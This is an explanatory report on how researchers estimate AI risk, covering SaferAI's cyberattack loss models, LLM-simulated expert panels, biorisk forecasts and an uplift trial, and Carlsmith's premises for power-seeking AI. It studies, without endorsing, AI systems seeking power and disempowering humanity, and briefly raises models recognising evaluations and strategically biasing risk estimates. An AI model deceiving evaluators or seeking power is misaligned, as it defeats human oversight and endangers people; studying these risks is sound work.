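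Each draw in SaferAI's simulation uses one expert, and every expert is equally likely to be picked, so the final expected loss is in effect the arithmetic mean of the experts' own expected losses. If eight experts expect a loss of $200 million a year and the ninth expects $10 billion, the result is about $1.3 billion, more than six times the estimate of eight of the nine. Something like this happened with the ransomware model, where the experts' combined distribution was so lopsided that its mean was higher than at least three quarters of the draws. The full distribution shows the disagreement, but the mean alone may mainly reflect the opinion of one or two experts.

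SaferAI weights its experts equally. It gives them simple calibration exercises as practice but does not use the results to set their weights. Some other elicitation methods give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

### From a benchmark score to a risk factor

SaferAI first tried its mapping from benchmark scores to risk factors on one step of one attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large US company and now has to create and deploy malware. In another study, professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of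 text. Cybench measures each task's difficulty by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for these five. For each task, experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its AI could solve.

The workshop took two hours. Experts had seven and a half minutes to read about a task and make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise. The researchers invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. They excluded two who had misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets of answers.

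With the AI models of the time, the experts put the group's chance of success at 30–35%, up from 25%. With a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they put it at 40–65%. The width of that second range came largely from a split between two discussion groups, which saw the same material but did not hear each other. These are the final estimates for the first three tasks, including those of two people who left halfway:

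| Task | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B replied, in effect, that real malware development is messier than solving puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model well. Testing AI on more puzzles would not settle this, because the groups disagreed about what solving puzzles implies for crime. Murray and colleagues conclude that the field needs tests closer to the real task, such as studies that compare people working with and without AI.

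The split between the groups is also a reason to be cautious about estimates revised after discussion. One member of Group B first answered 75% for the easiest task and came down to 30% after hearing the others, which seems to have corrected a misunderstanding. But on the fourth task, a member of Group A went from 40% to 55% after talking to two colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. If that person had sat with Group B, the estimate might well have gone down. Agreement within a group can come from shared evidence or from social pressure, and the final numbers aren't enough to tell which.

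Ordering the tasks by difficulty also caused problems. On average, the three members of Group A who rated both tasks thought an AI that could solve Unbreakable would be slightly *less* useful than one that could only reach Network Tools, which is inconsistent if the first AI can also do everything the second can. One of them explained that Unbreakable was more tedious than creative, so the longer solving time was weak evidence of skill. Some participants, however, felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

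For the nine cyber models, the researchers considered more than 20 benchmarks and kept two. They used Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for factors that involve breaking into software in actual use. BountyBench contains 40 real flaws that companies had paid people for reporting. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so a language model ranked its tasks in several ways, and a human expert checked part of the combined ranking. The instructions were also more precise than in the pilot, defining "can solve" as succeeding at a task more than nine times out of ten.

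The best scores Murray and colleagues used in October 2025 were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. They matched each percentage to one task on the difficulty scale, then used the experts' values for an AI that can solve tasks up to that difficulty. This is an approximation, since AI systems do not solve tasks in strict order and two systems with the same score may have solved different ones. Several of the attacks begin with deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests. The estimates for those steps rest on the assumption that a model good at hacking puzzles will also be good at writing a convincing email.

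### When a benchmark saturates

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Murray and colleagues made it a rule to choose only benchmarks on which the best systems still scored far below the maximum, but benchmarks that meet this rule do not meet it for long. On Cybench, the best models solved about an eighth of the tasks in May 2024 and more than half by October 2025.

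After saturation, the lookup gives every new system the same value. Suppose the experts assign some step a probability of 0.5 for an AI that can just solve the hardest task. A system that finds the task trivial also gets 0.5, as does its successor a year later. The experts' instructions also describe an AI that mostly fails at anything harder than the task in question, so the top value applies to a weaker system than the one under assessment. If more capability helps attackers, the estimate is too low. The estimate can also be too high if a developer trained the model on the benchmark's tasks, because a near-perfect score then overstates what the model can do elsewhere.

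Fabien, a commenter on SaferAI's LessWrong post, did not think the benchmark scores of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview were very informative about its potential impact. SaferAI agreed that relying on two cybersecurity benchmarks was "probably the main limitation" of its approach. It added that experts had sometimes complained that the task they were shown had little to do with the step they had to estimate.

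SaferAI is now trying to add other evidence, including incident records, transcripts of what AI models do, and tests in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI has to attack from start to finish. These should remain informative for longer than benchmarks, but the experts would have to estimate the factors again for each new indicator. If that takes a month or more per risk model, a benchmark could become saturated again before all nine risk models are up to date.

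### Language models as substitute experts

One way to speed this up is to ask language models for the estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that they have absorbed a large technical literature, and that a panel of them is cheap, fast, easy to rerun and able to produce thousands of estimates. SaferAI used simulated experts for the eight cyber risk models that had no human panel. It also used them for the ransomware model, which did have one, to compare the simulated and human estimates.

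The researchers wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each in turn. One profile in their methods paper is a "red team operator", who tests companies' systems by attacking them with permission. They prompted the model to work through the benchmark task, the baseline and the possible range before answering. A second round did not improve the estimates much, so they used only one. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

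On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37. In the full model, the increase in total risk due to AI differed between the two panels by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons.

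The simulated experts agreed closely with the humans on the questions where agreement was easiest. Everyone started from the same baseline probability and raised it modestly, so their answers had little room to differ. In the pilot, all seven final answers for the easiest task fell between 25.5% and 30%, so a program that added two points to every baseline would have matched them well.

The comparison also covers only one of the nine models, and it involves just nine people and five versions of the same language model. The five versions agreed with each other more than the people did, as might be expected since they all come from one system. They sometimes rated a more capable AI as less helpful to attackers. The people became less certain as the hypothetical AI's abilities went further beyond those of existing systems, but the five versions did not.

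One of these habits distorted the results. In two of the nine models, current AI appeared to *reduce* the expected damage, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools can mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and partly because of how they gave ranges. The earlier range of 5 to 55 attempts, with 15 the most likely value, has a mean of 20. If a simulated expert keeps 15 as the most likely value but gives a symmetric range of 12 to 18, the mean falls to 15. The expected damage then drops by a quarter, even though nobody has claimed that AI makes the attack less likely to work.

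In further checks, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts could predict roughly how long human teams had taken on Cybench tasks from the task descriptions alone. Their estimates rose when the attacker was more skilled and fell when the defences were better. The estimates were also similar whether a system's ability was described with Cybench or with BountyBench. These are reasonable tests of coherence, but estimates can pass all of them and still be ten times too high.

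Close agreement between simulated and human experts would not show that the simulated ones are accurate, because nobody knows whether the humans are right. In one check, two human groups disagreed, and the simulated experts' answers closely followed those of only one. The language model was probably trained on much of what the human experts have read, so both may make the same mistakes. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method is circular, because a language model is estimating the danger of the same kind of system. As models become better at recognising evaluations, they might bias such estimates strategically. This is a good reason to keep people in the process, even if simulated experts eventually predict as well as human ones.

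### How good the forecasts are

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. In AI, these are mainly forecasts about capabilities, because new benchmark results come out every few weeks.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and superforecasters, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. A wrong guess about when an AI will be able to solve a task doesn't affect SaferAI's lookup, because its experts estimate what would follow if an AI could solve the task, and the analyst supplies the actual score. Such errors matter a great deal, however, to anyone who uses this kind of model to predict the damage three years from now.

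Nobody has run an equivalent test on forecasts of catastrophic harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shows why that is difficult. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median specialist estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. The forecasts are for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, but that year's outcome will probably be weak evidence about which figure is more accurate. The probability of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% on the lower estimate and 98.5% on the higher one, so it would take about 190 such years in a row to favour the lower figure by ten to one.

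Superforecasters' good record on other subjects may not carry over to AI risk. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that skilled generalists could match specialists on some questions, but they left open whether this holds for something as technical as AI's effect on one step of a cyberattack.

Predictions about cybercrime are easier to test because attacks are frequent. SaferAI's ransomware model predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal data. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to detect. They also want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people with hacking tasks. Those experiments would be a cleaner test because the number of real attacks also depends on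 defences, policing and what victims are willing to pay, all of which change while AI improves.

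## What the models of cyber and biological misuse estimate

SaferAI's nine cyber models estimate average yearly losses in dollars. The main estimates for biological attacks are yearly probabilities of an epidemic. Both kinds of estimate depend on how much AI helps an attacker, which the cyber modellers inferred from benchmark scores. For biology, a randomised trial also measured part of that help directly.

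### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues multiply the same four factors in every scenario: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They grade attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A level 1 attacker is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. Level 3 is a team of about ten professionals with $1 million. Level 5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

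| Attacker's level | Attack | Expected loss with AI of late 2025, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice fraud by email | Higher, with the largest increase of the nine |
| 2 | Stealing data and threatening to publish it | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing login details to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Overloading a company's online services | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small and medium companies | Higher |
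| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity utility | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large, multi-state utility | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

The researchers also estimated losses for a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench, which were higher still. According to the simulated experts, the AI of late 2025 could not meaningfully help with the most sophisticated part of the attack on the large utility, but an AI able to solve the hardest tasks probably could. If this is right, the risk could rise suddenly when AI becomes able to solve those tasks, and the trend from earlier systems would not predict the rise.

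The two decreases arise partly because the simulated experts tend to give narrow, symmetric ranges. This tendency also lowered individual factors in several other scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed it. The estimated increases may therefore also be too small. The human panel's much higher estimates for ransomware against small and medium companies support this.

Two assumptions, however, raise the estimates. The first is that every attacker has unrestricted access to AI's capabilities and makes full use of them, since people can still get around the safeguards on even the most advanced systems. The second is that defences don't improve. The results therefore describe how much AI could add to the risk if safeguards had no effect. Murray and colleagues say they could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, and that this factor will matter more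 as safeguards improve.

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They think comparisons within and between scenarios are more useful.

### Ransomware from baseline to result

Murray and colleagues publish the whole baseline calculation for only one scenario, which covers small and medium companies with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The attackers are teams of about ten people, known as affiliates, who rent ransomware from its makers and share the takings.

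Nobody has a count of these teams, so the researchers began with a guess of 700 affiliates worldwide and narrowed it down:

```
700 affiliates
→ 200 are professional teams of about ten
→  80 of those attack companies of this size
→  32 of those both lock and steal data
→  10 of those get in by the route in this scenario
```

With other plausible fractions, the answer could be as low as 1 or as high as 40.

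They made three estimates of how many attacks a team attempts each year: 150 from the hours of work an attack takes, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from the income a team would need to stay together. They chose 200, giving the most weight to the first estimate.

An attempt has to get through nine uncertain steps. The researchers gave each step a probability of between 50% and 90%, which gives an attempt a 6.4% chance of success overall. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so ransoms add $165,000 to the average cost. Recovery and lost business therefore make up about four fifths of the total, and the criminals gain nothing from that share.

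10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The table below repeats this multiplication with the simulated experts' most likely value for each factor. The chances of success and the totals are products of those values, and Murray and colleagues do not report them. The baseline total is slightly above $102 million because the damage is not rounded down.

| | Baseline | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
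|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per team | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Product | $104 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

On this rough comparison, AI from late 2025 multiplies the damage by 2.5, and AI that solves both benchmarks multiplies it by 5.7. No single change is dramatic. In the middle column, the number of attempts rises by less than a tenth and the damage per success by about an eighth.

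The full simulation's estimates are much less precise. With the AI of late 2025, 90% of the draws fall between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, and the most likely value is about $103 million. With an AI that solves both benchmarks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion, and the most likely value is $196 million. The $103 million is not comparable with the $102 million baseline, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of each factor, while the $103 million is the peak of the simulated distribution for the total. When the ranges are this wide and lopsided, the peak of the total can be far below the product of the separate peaks.

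The human experts who studied this scenario disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some thought a new team's main obstacle was getting accepted by an established ransomware maker, rather than technical skill, and AI can't do much to help a team get accepted. One such maker had asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought new teams could manage without a partner, especially in countries where the law is weak. The experts also disagreed about ransoms. Criminals already demand roughly what a company can afford, so there is little room for AI to raise the price unless it helps them find more frightening threats.

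Murray and colleagues compared their baseline with recorded ransom payments. Their model implies about $21 million a year in ransoms for the 100 people in its ten teams. If the roughly 3,000 people they believe work as affiliates earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million worldwide in 2024. The two totals are reasonably close, but the comparison tests only the ransoms, which are a fifth of the damage, and the 3,000 figure is a guess.

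The number of attacks supports the baseline less well. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, had about 190 affiliates and attacked more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three per affiliate per year. The baseline implies about 13 successes a year per team, or 1.3 per team member. It is therefore too low by a factor of about 2.5 if a LockBit affiliate was typically one person, and too high by a factor of about four if it was typically a team of ten. Murray and colleagues treat an affiliate as a team when they count attackers, but as a person when they use these records to estimate attempts. Finding out how many people a typical affiliate included would improve the estimate more than collecting another round of opinions about AI.

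### Which factors account for the increase

When several factors rise together, it isn't obvious how much of the extra damage to attribute to each. Suppose damage starts at $100 million, and the number of attempts and the chance of success both rise by half. Whichever change is counted first adds $50 million, and the other adds $75 million.

Murray and colleagues deal with this using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method considers every order in which the factors could change and gives each factor its average contribution. The researchers apply it to the logarithm of the damage. Multiplying damage by 1.5 always adds the same amount to its logarithm, so the order no longer matters and the calculation becomes simple:

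```
factor's share = log(value with AI / baseline value)
                 ÷ sum of the sizes of these logs for all factors
```

In the middle column of the ransomware table, the number of teams grows by a factor of 1.20, attempts by 1.08, the chance of success by 1.71 and damage per success by 1.12. The shares are therefore about 20%, 8%, 59% and 13%. Murray and colleagues use averages instead of most likely values, so their shares may differ.

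No factor consistently drove the estimated increase across the nine scenarios. The factor that mattered most in one scenario could have a negligible effect in another, or even fall. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks attract more police attention and need more infrastructure, and that AI does not remove either limit.

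AI raised the estimated chance of success in seven of the nine scenarios, all except espionage and the theft of data for extortion. Data theft still had one of the largest increases in the number of attacks, so defenders would mainly face more attempts rather than more effective ones. Within an attack, the steps that contributed most to changes in the chance of success were getting in, running malicious code, gaining wider permissions, spreading through the network and doing the final damage. In some scenarios, however, AI lowered the estimated chance of getting in.

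The researchers included a small and a large target for both ransomware and sabotage to see whether AI would let attackers take on bigger victims. For ransomware, they found no clear sign of this. The number of teams attacking small companies grew, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For sabotage of electricity utilities, the number of attackers grew more for the large target, but successful attacks grew more for the small one.

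A safeguard can remove more of the increase in damage than the Shapley share of the factor it targets. If a safeguard returned the chance of a successful ransomware attack to 6.4%, the damage in the middle column would fall from about $260 million to $150 million. That removes about 70% of the increase, although the factor's share is 59%. Because the factors multiply one another, removing one also shrinks the effect of the rest. Comparing safeguards therefore requires rerunning the model with each one in place.

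### The estimated risk of an epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a way to convert the results of AI companies' tests for dangerous biological capabilities into risk estimates. It uses a simple model based on historical cases, expert opinion and reference-class forecasting, which starts from how often comparable events have happened.

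In the headline estimate, the yearly probability that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This assumes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and that a study of operational risk also finds significant results. Over ten years at a constant yearly rate, the probability would rise from about 1% to nearly 6%.

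This amounts to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage, by the report's estimate. If those deaths result from the half-percentage-point increase, the average epidemic in the model kills about 2 million people. Estimated damage is higher in scenarios where AI also helps discover new viruses. Specialists and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median ranges, all with high uncertainty.

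The same increase in percentage points can mean very different things for risk, depending on how many people already have the skill. In a hypothetical case where AI raises the share of undergraduates who could make such a virus by 10 points, the number who could do it would be six times as large if the share started at 2%, but only 1.5 times as large if it started at 20%. Any real estimate needs a starting share, which is hard to measure because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to demonstrate the skill.

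The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey covers any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, not just those started by a lone terrorist. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the survey's median specialist put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% given AI capabilities that include matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The increase of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and possibly more because the question set no upper limit on deaths.

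The survey also covered how various safeguards would change the risk. By the median specialist's estimates, safeguards that only stop language models from helping attackers could remove at most 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points, because the other 0.3 existed without that help. Measures that make an attack harder with or without AI could reduce both parts.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a sixfold increase, and the survey estimates a fivefold one. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two projects were independent. Bridget Williams, the survey's first author, also helped run a forecasting survey for the GovAI paper, and several of her co-authors took part in the discussions and interviews that informed it. The projects also start from different conditions and count different events, so the similar ratios may be partly coincidence.

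### Measured uplift in the laboratory

Both epidemic estimates assume that AI has reached some level of usefulness. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that measured that usefulness. Advanced language models were already beating experts on some biology benchmarks, but those benchmarks do not test hands-on skill or whether a beginner can get good advice from a model and apply it over a long project.

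The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without language models. They registered the design in advance, settled the statistical analysis before they knew who had been in which group, and had the results judged independently. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the people with AI and 6.6% of those without it.

Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have removed most of the difference. A standard 95% interval calculated from these counts runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, which excludes GovAI's assumed increase of 10 points. The trial is therefore some evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not meet the report's condition, although its tasks and participants differed from those in GovAI's hypothetical test.

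The trial is much less informative about ratios. The same counts are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it. A later statistical model estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times, also with a wide interval. That estimate is well within the range the counts allow. The trial therefore doesn't prove either that AI gives no help or that it gives a 40% improvement.

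The trial also gave forecasters a rare chance to check their predictions against a measured result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but this may be partly because they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

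The forecasters expected the likelihood of an outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, which implies that they see laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles. An attacker also needs intent, materials and the ability to avoid being caught, and a better laboratory assistant may not help much with those.

As a rough illustration, if each fivefold increase in measured uplift doubles the risk, as these forecasters implied, an uplift of 1.4 times would raise the risk by about 16%, from 0.3% a year to 0.35%. That is far below the 1.5% that specialists gave in 2025 for a world in which language models did well on certain tests. The two surveys asked about different conditions, so their results may be consistent. Still, the 1.5% is hard to interpret without knowing whether the specialists assumed that success on tests would turn into success in a laboratory.

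None of this shows how much newer models help. Improved written advice may add little if novices failed mainly because they lacked hands-on practice, but newer models could help considerably more if novices failed because the models made mistakes or because they didn't know what to ask. Distinguishing these explanations would require another trial with newer models. The result also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who face different obstacles and may ask much better questions.

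Murray and colleagues would also like more controlled studies, but they point out that some are impossible, such as a realistic trial of a state's top intelligence unit attacking a weapons manufacturer. Trials are also limited to existing systems, whereas experts can estimate the effect of a more capable one.

The biology result is a reason to be sceptical of their mapping from benchmarks to risk, but benchmarks may be a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks. Hacking benchmarks and real attacks both take place on computers, where an AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself, whereas a person had to do the laboratory work.

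### Wide ranges and rare outcomes

The cyber and biological estimates are very sensitive to a few numbers that nobody has measured well. In the ransomware baseline, changing only the number of teams from 1 to 40 raises the estimated annual loss from about $10 million to $410 million. Murray and colleagues found that all four main factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty in total risk, so measuring one precisely would leave much of that uncertainty. GovAI's estimate also depends heavily on how many people already have the skill and how many of them would want to use it.

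High but unlikely values also have a large effect on the averages. In the ransomware simulation with the AI of late 2025, one draw in twenty exceeds $1.75 billion. Those draws add at least $87 million to the expected annual loss, which is not far below the simulation's most likely value for the whole scenario. In the epidemic estimates, the expected deaths come entirely from the few years that have an epidemic.

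If the highest draws from the ransomware model are right, criminals are doing that much damage every year, and better reporting by victims would reveal it fairly soon. Epidemics are too rare to check the epidemic estimate this way, so researchers can improve it only by studying its parts, as the laboratory trial did for one part.

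## Estimating the chance of losing control of AI

Researchers can test one part of a biological attack in a laboratory and study real epidemics. But people have never permanently lost control of their future to machines, so anyone estimating the chance of it has no past cases to count or baseline to adjust. The estimate is a degree of confidence, which is what Kaplan and Garrick mean by probability.

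*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes two ways to estimate the chance of losing control of AI. With an inside view, forecasters break the event into causes and steps and judge each one. With an outside view, they start from comparable cases, such as earlier technologies that transformed society. Both depend on judgement, because forecasters have to choose which steps or cases to use.

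*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI differs from familiar dangers only in degree. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested expert opinion. They can't avoid a choice by waiting for better numbers, because doing nothing is one of the options. That is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate reliable. If one person says 5% and another says 0.1%, no series of outcomes will show who is better calibrated.

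### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took the inside view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and much of the later work starts from his argument. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. He asks whether such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, so it need not kill everyone.

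The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises, and Carlsmith reported their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

| Premise (each assumes that the ones above it are true) | Carlsmith, 2021 | His running product | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
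| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
| 5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
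| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. The 40% for the fifth premise is conditional on the first four being true. He puts it no higher because $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people might still contain the systems responsible after that much damage. He doubts the second premise mainly because collections of narrow, specialised systems may do most of the useful work.

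In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. In November 2025, he gave a "double-digit" probability in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That estimate has no end date, so it isn't directly comparable with the estimates for 2070.

The product is sensitive to small changes that all go the same way. If each premise rises by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, the result is 12.7%:

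0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 0.127

If the probability of each premise falls by ten points, the result is 1.6%. Few people could say whether their confidence in a premise is 40% or 50%, so an eightfold range is hard to avoid. Carlsmith's low and high values gave about 1% and 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

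The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about what would happen once the world had dangerous AI systems that looked attractive to deploy. They thought the first three premises were more likely than he did. Multiplying their figures for these premises gives a 42% chance that such systems will exist, twice his 21%. But their figure for the fifth premise is an eighth of his. Further research on how soon powerful AI will arrive would therefore do little to bring the two sides together, while evidence about how well people contain failing AI systems might do a lot.

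Part of the gap comes from the sixth premise, that a future without human control would be much worse, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of philosophy rather than forecasting. If the superforecasters had given this premise 95% instead of 40%, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### The objection to multiplying many steps

Critics say this way of reasoning produces low numbers almost automatically. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named it the multiple stage fallacy. People are reluctant to call any step 99% likely, so each extra step lowers the total. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%. Splitting each step in two and giving every part 90% lowers the total to 12%, although the event is the same.

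People may also fail to take the earlier premises fully into account. Suppose controlling AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and that three things must go wrong to cause a disaster. Each has an 80% chance of going wrong if control is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Viewed separately, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But the first failure is evidence that control is hard, which makes the second more likely. The correct estimates for the three steps are 50%, 68% and 76%, which multiply to 26%.

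A separate problem is that there may be more than one route to disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's argument, in which six conditions must all hold, with that of the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough. If four independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 19%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) agrees that the risk by 2070 is at least 5%, but calls 5% much too low.

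*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects to Carlsmith's choice to list what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to occur. Eli would instead list what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Whichever outcome an analyst breaks into steps tends to look improbable. For example, if safety needs five successes and each has a probability of 80%, the chance of reaching it is 33%.

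Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He states the premises as conditional probabilities, so multiplying them is correct if people estimate them properly. He also accepts that his total is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second premise. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His main reply is that using fewer steps can hide conditions that must all hold for some events to happen, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better.

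He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and versions that estimate the chance that things will go well. All imply a risk of about 5%. Their agreement is a weak test because he made the numbers consistent with one another, and he doubts that the exercise removes much bias.

The superforecasters' estimates provide some outside evidence. Their overall estimate for all six premises together was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians, and the objection predicts a gap in this direction. However, the product of the medians can differ from the median overall estimate even when every forecaster is consistent. If one forecaster gives two steps 20% and 90%, a second gives 90% and 20%, and a third gives 20% for both, the medians multiply to 4%, but the median of their own totals is 18%. The gap is therefore a reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't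 show how large the bias is.

The objection does not establish that the true risk is high, and intuitions differ on whether the total estimate is too low or too high. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that 5% means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too confident. Carlsmith, by contrast, worried that the story is "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong.

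### Models that combine several arguments

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* tries to include doubts of this second kind. Its interactive model, built in the Analytica software, starts from Carlsmith's premises and lets users enter their own probabilities or those of reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess his report. The median reviewer's numbers imply a 9.15% chance of catastrophe. Because the reviewers disagreed so much, the modellers fitted a curve to their answers. It implies that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17% and about 5% would put it above 27%.

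Users then add outside-view arguments and decide how much weight to give each view. With a simple weighted average, an inside view of 9% that counts three times as much as an outside view of 1% gives 7%. With the weights reversed, the result is 3%. The model shows the chosen weights but includes no evidence about which weights are right. Some reviewers rejected Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem, so the model has no total for them, and the median leaves out the critics who reject the premises altogether.

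A second model, a Bayesian network posted online for discussion, accounts for causes that affect several steps. For instance, a strong incentive to build advanced AI is also an incentive to deploy it. The network puts the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists by 2070, the risk by that year rises to 5.3%. The two figures for 2070 imply only about a 32% chance that AGI will exist by then, which looks low given how often forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 7.9% risk if his first premise holds, so the two models differ more on when the technology will arrive than on how dangerous it will be.

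Another claim in the explanation that accompanies the network is that spelling out hidden causes corrects errors. In the example given, AGI is feasible with probability 30%, and someone builds it with probability 80% if it is feasible, so the overall chance that someone builds it is 24%. Adding incentives reduces this to 17%, but only because the new numbers imply a 56% chance that someone builds AGI if it is feasible, instead of 80%. The two estimates disagree, and the modeller still has to decide which one to believe.

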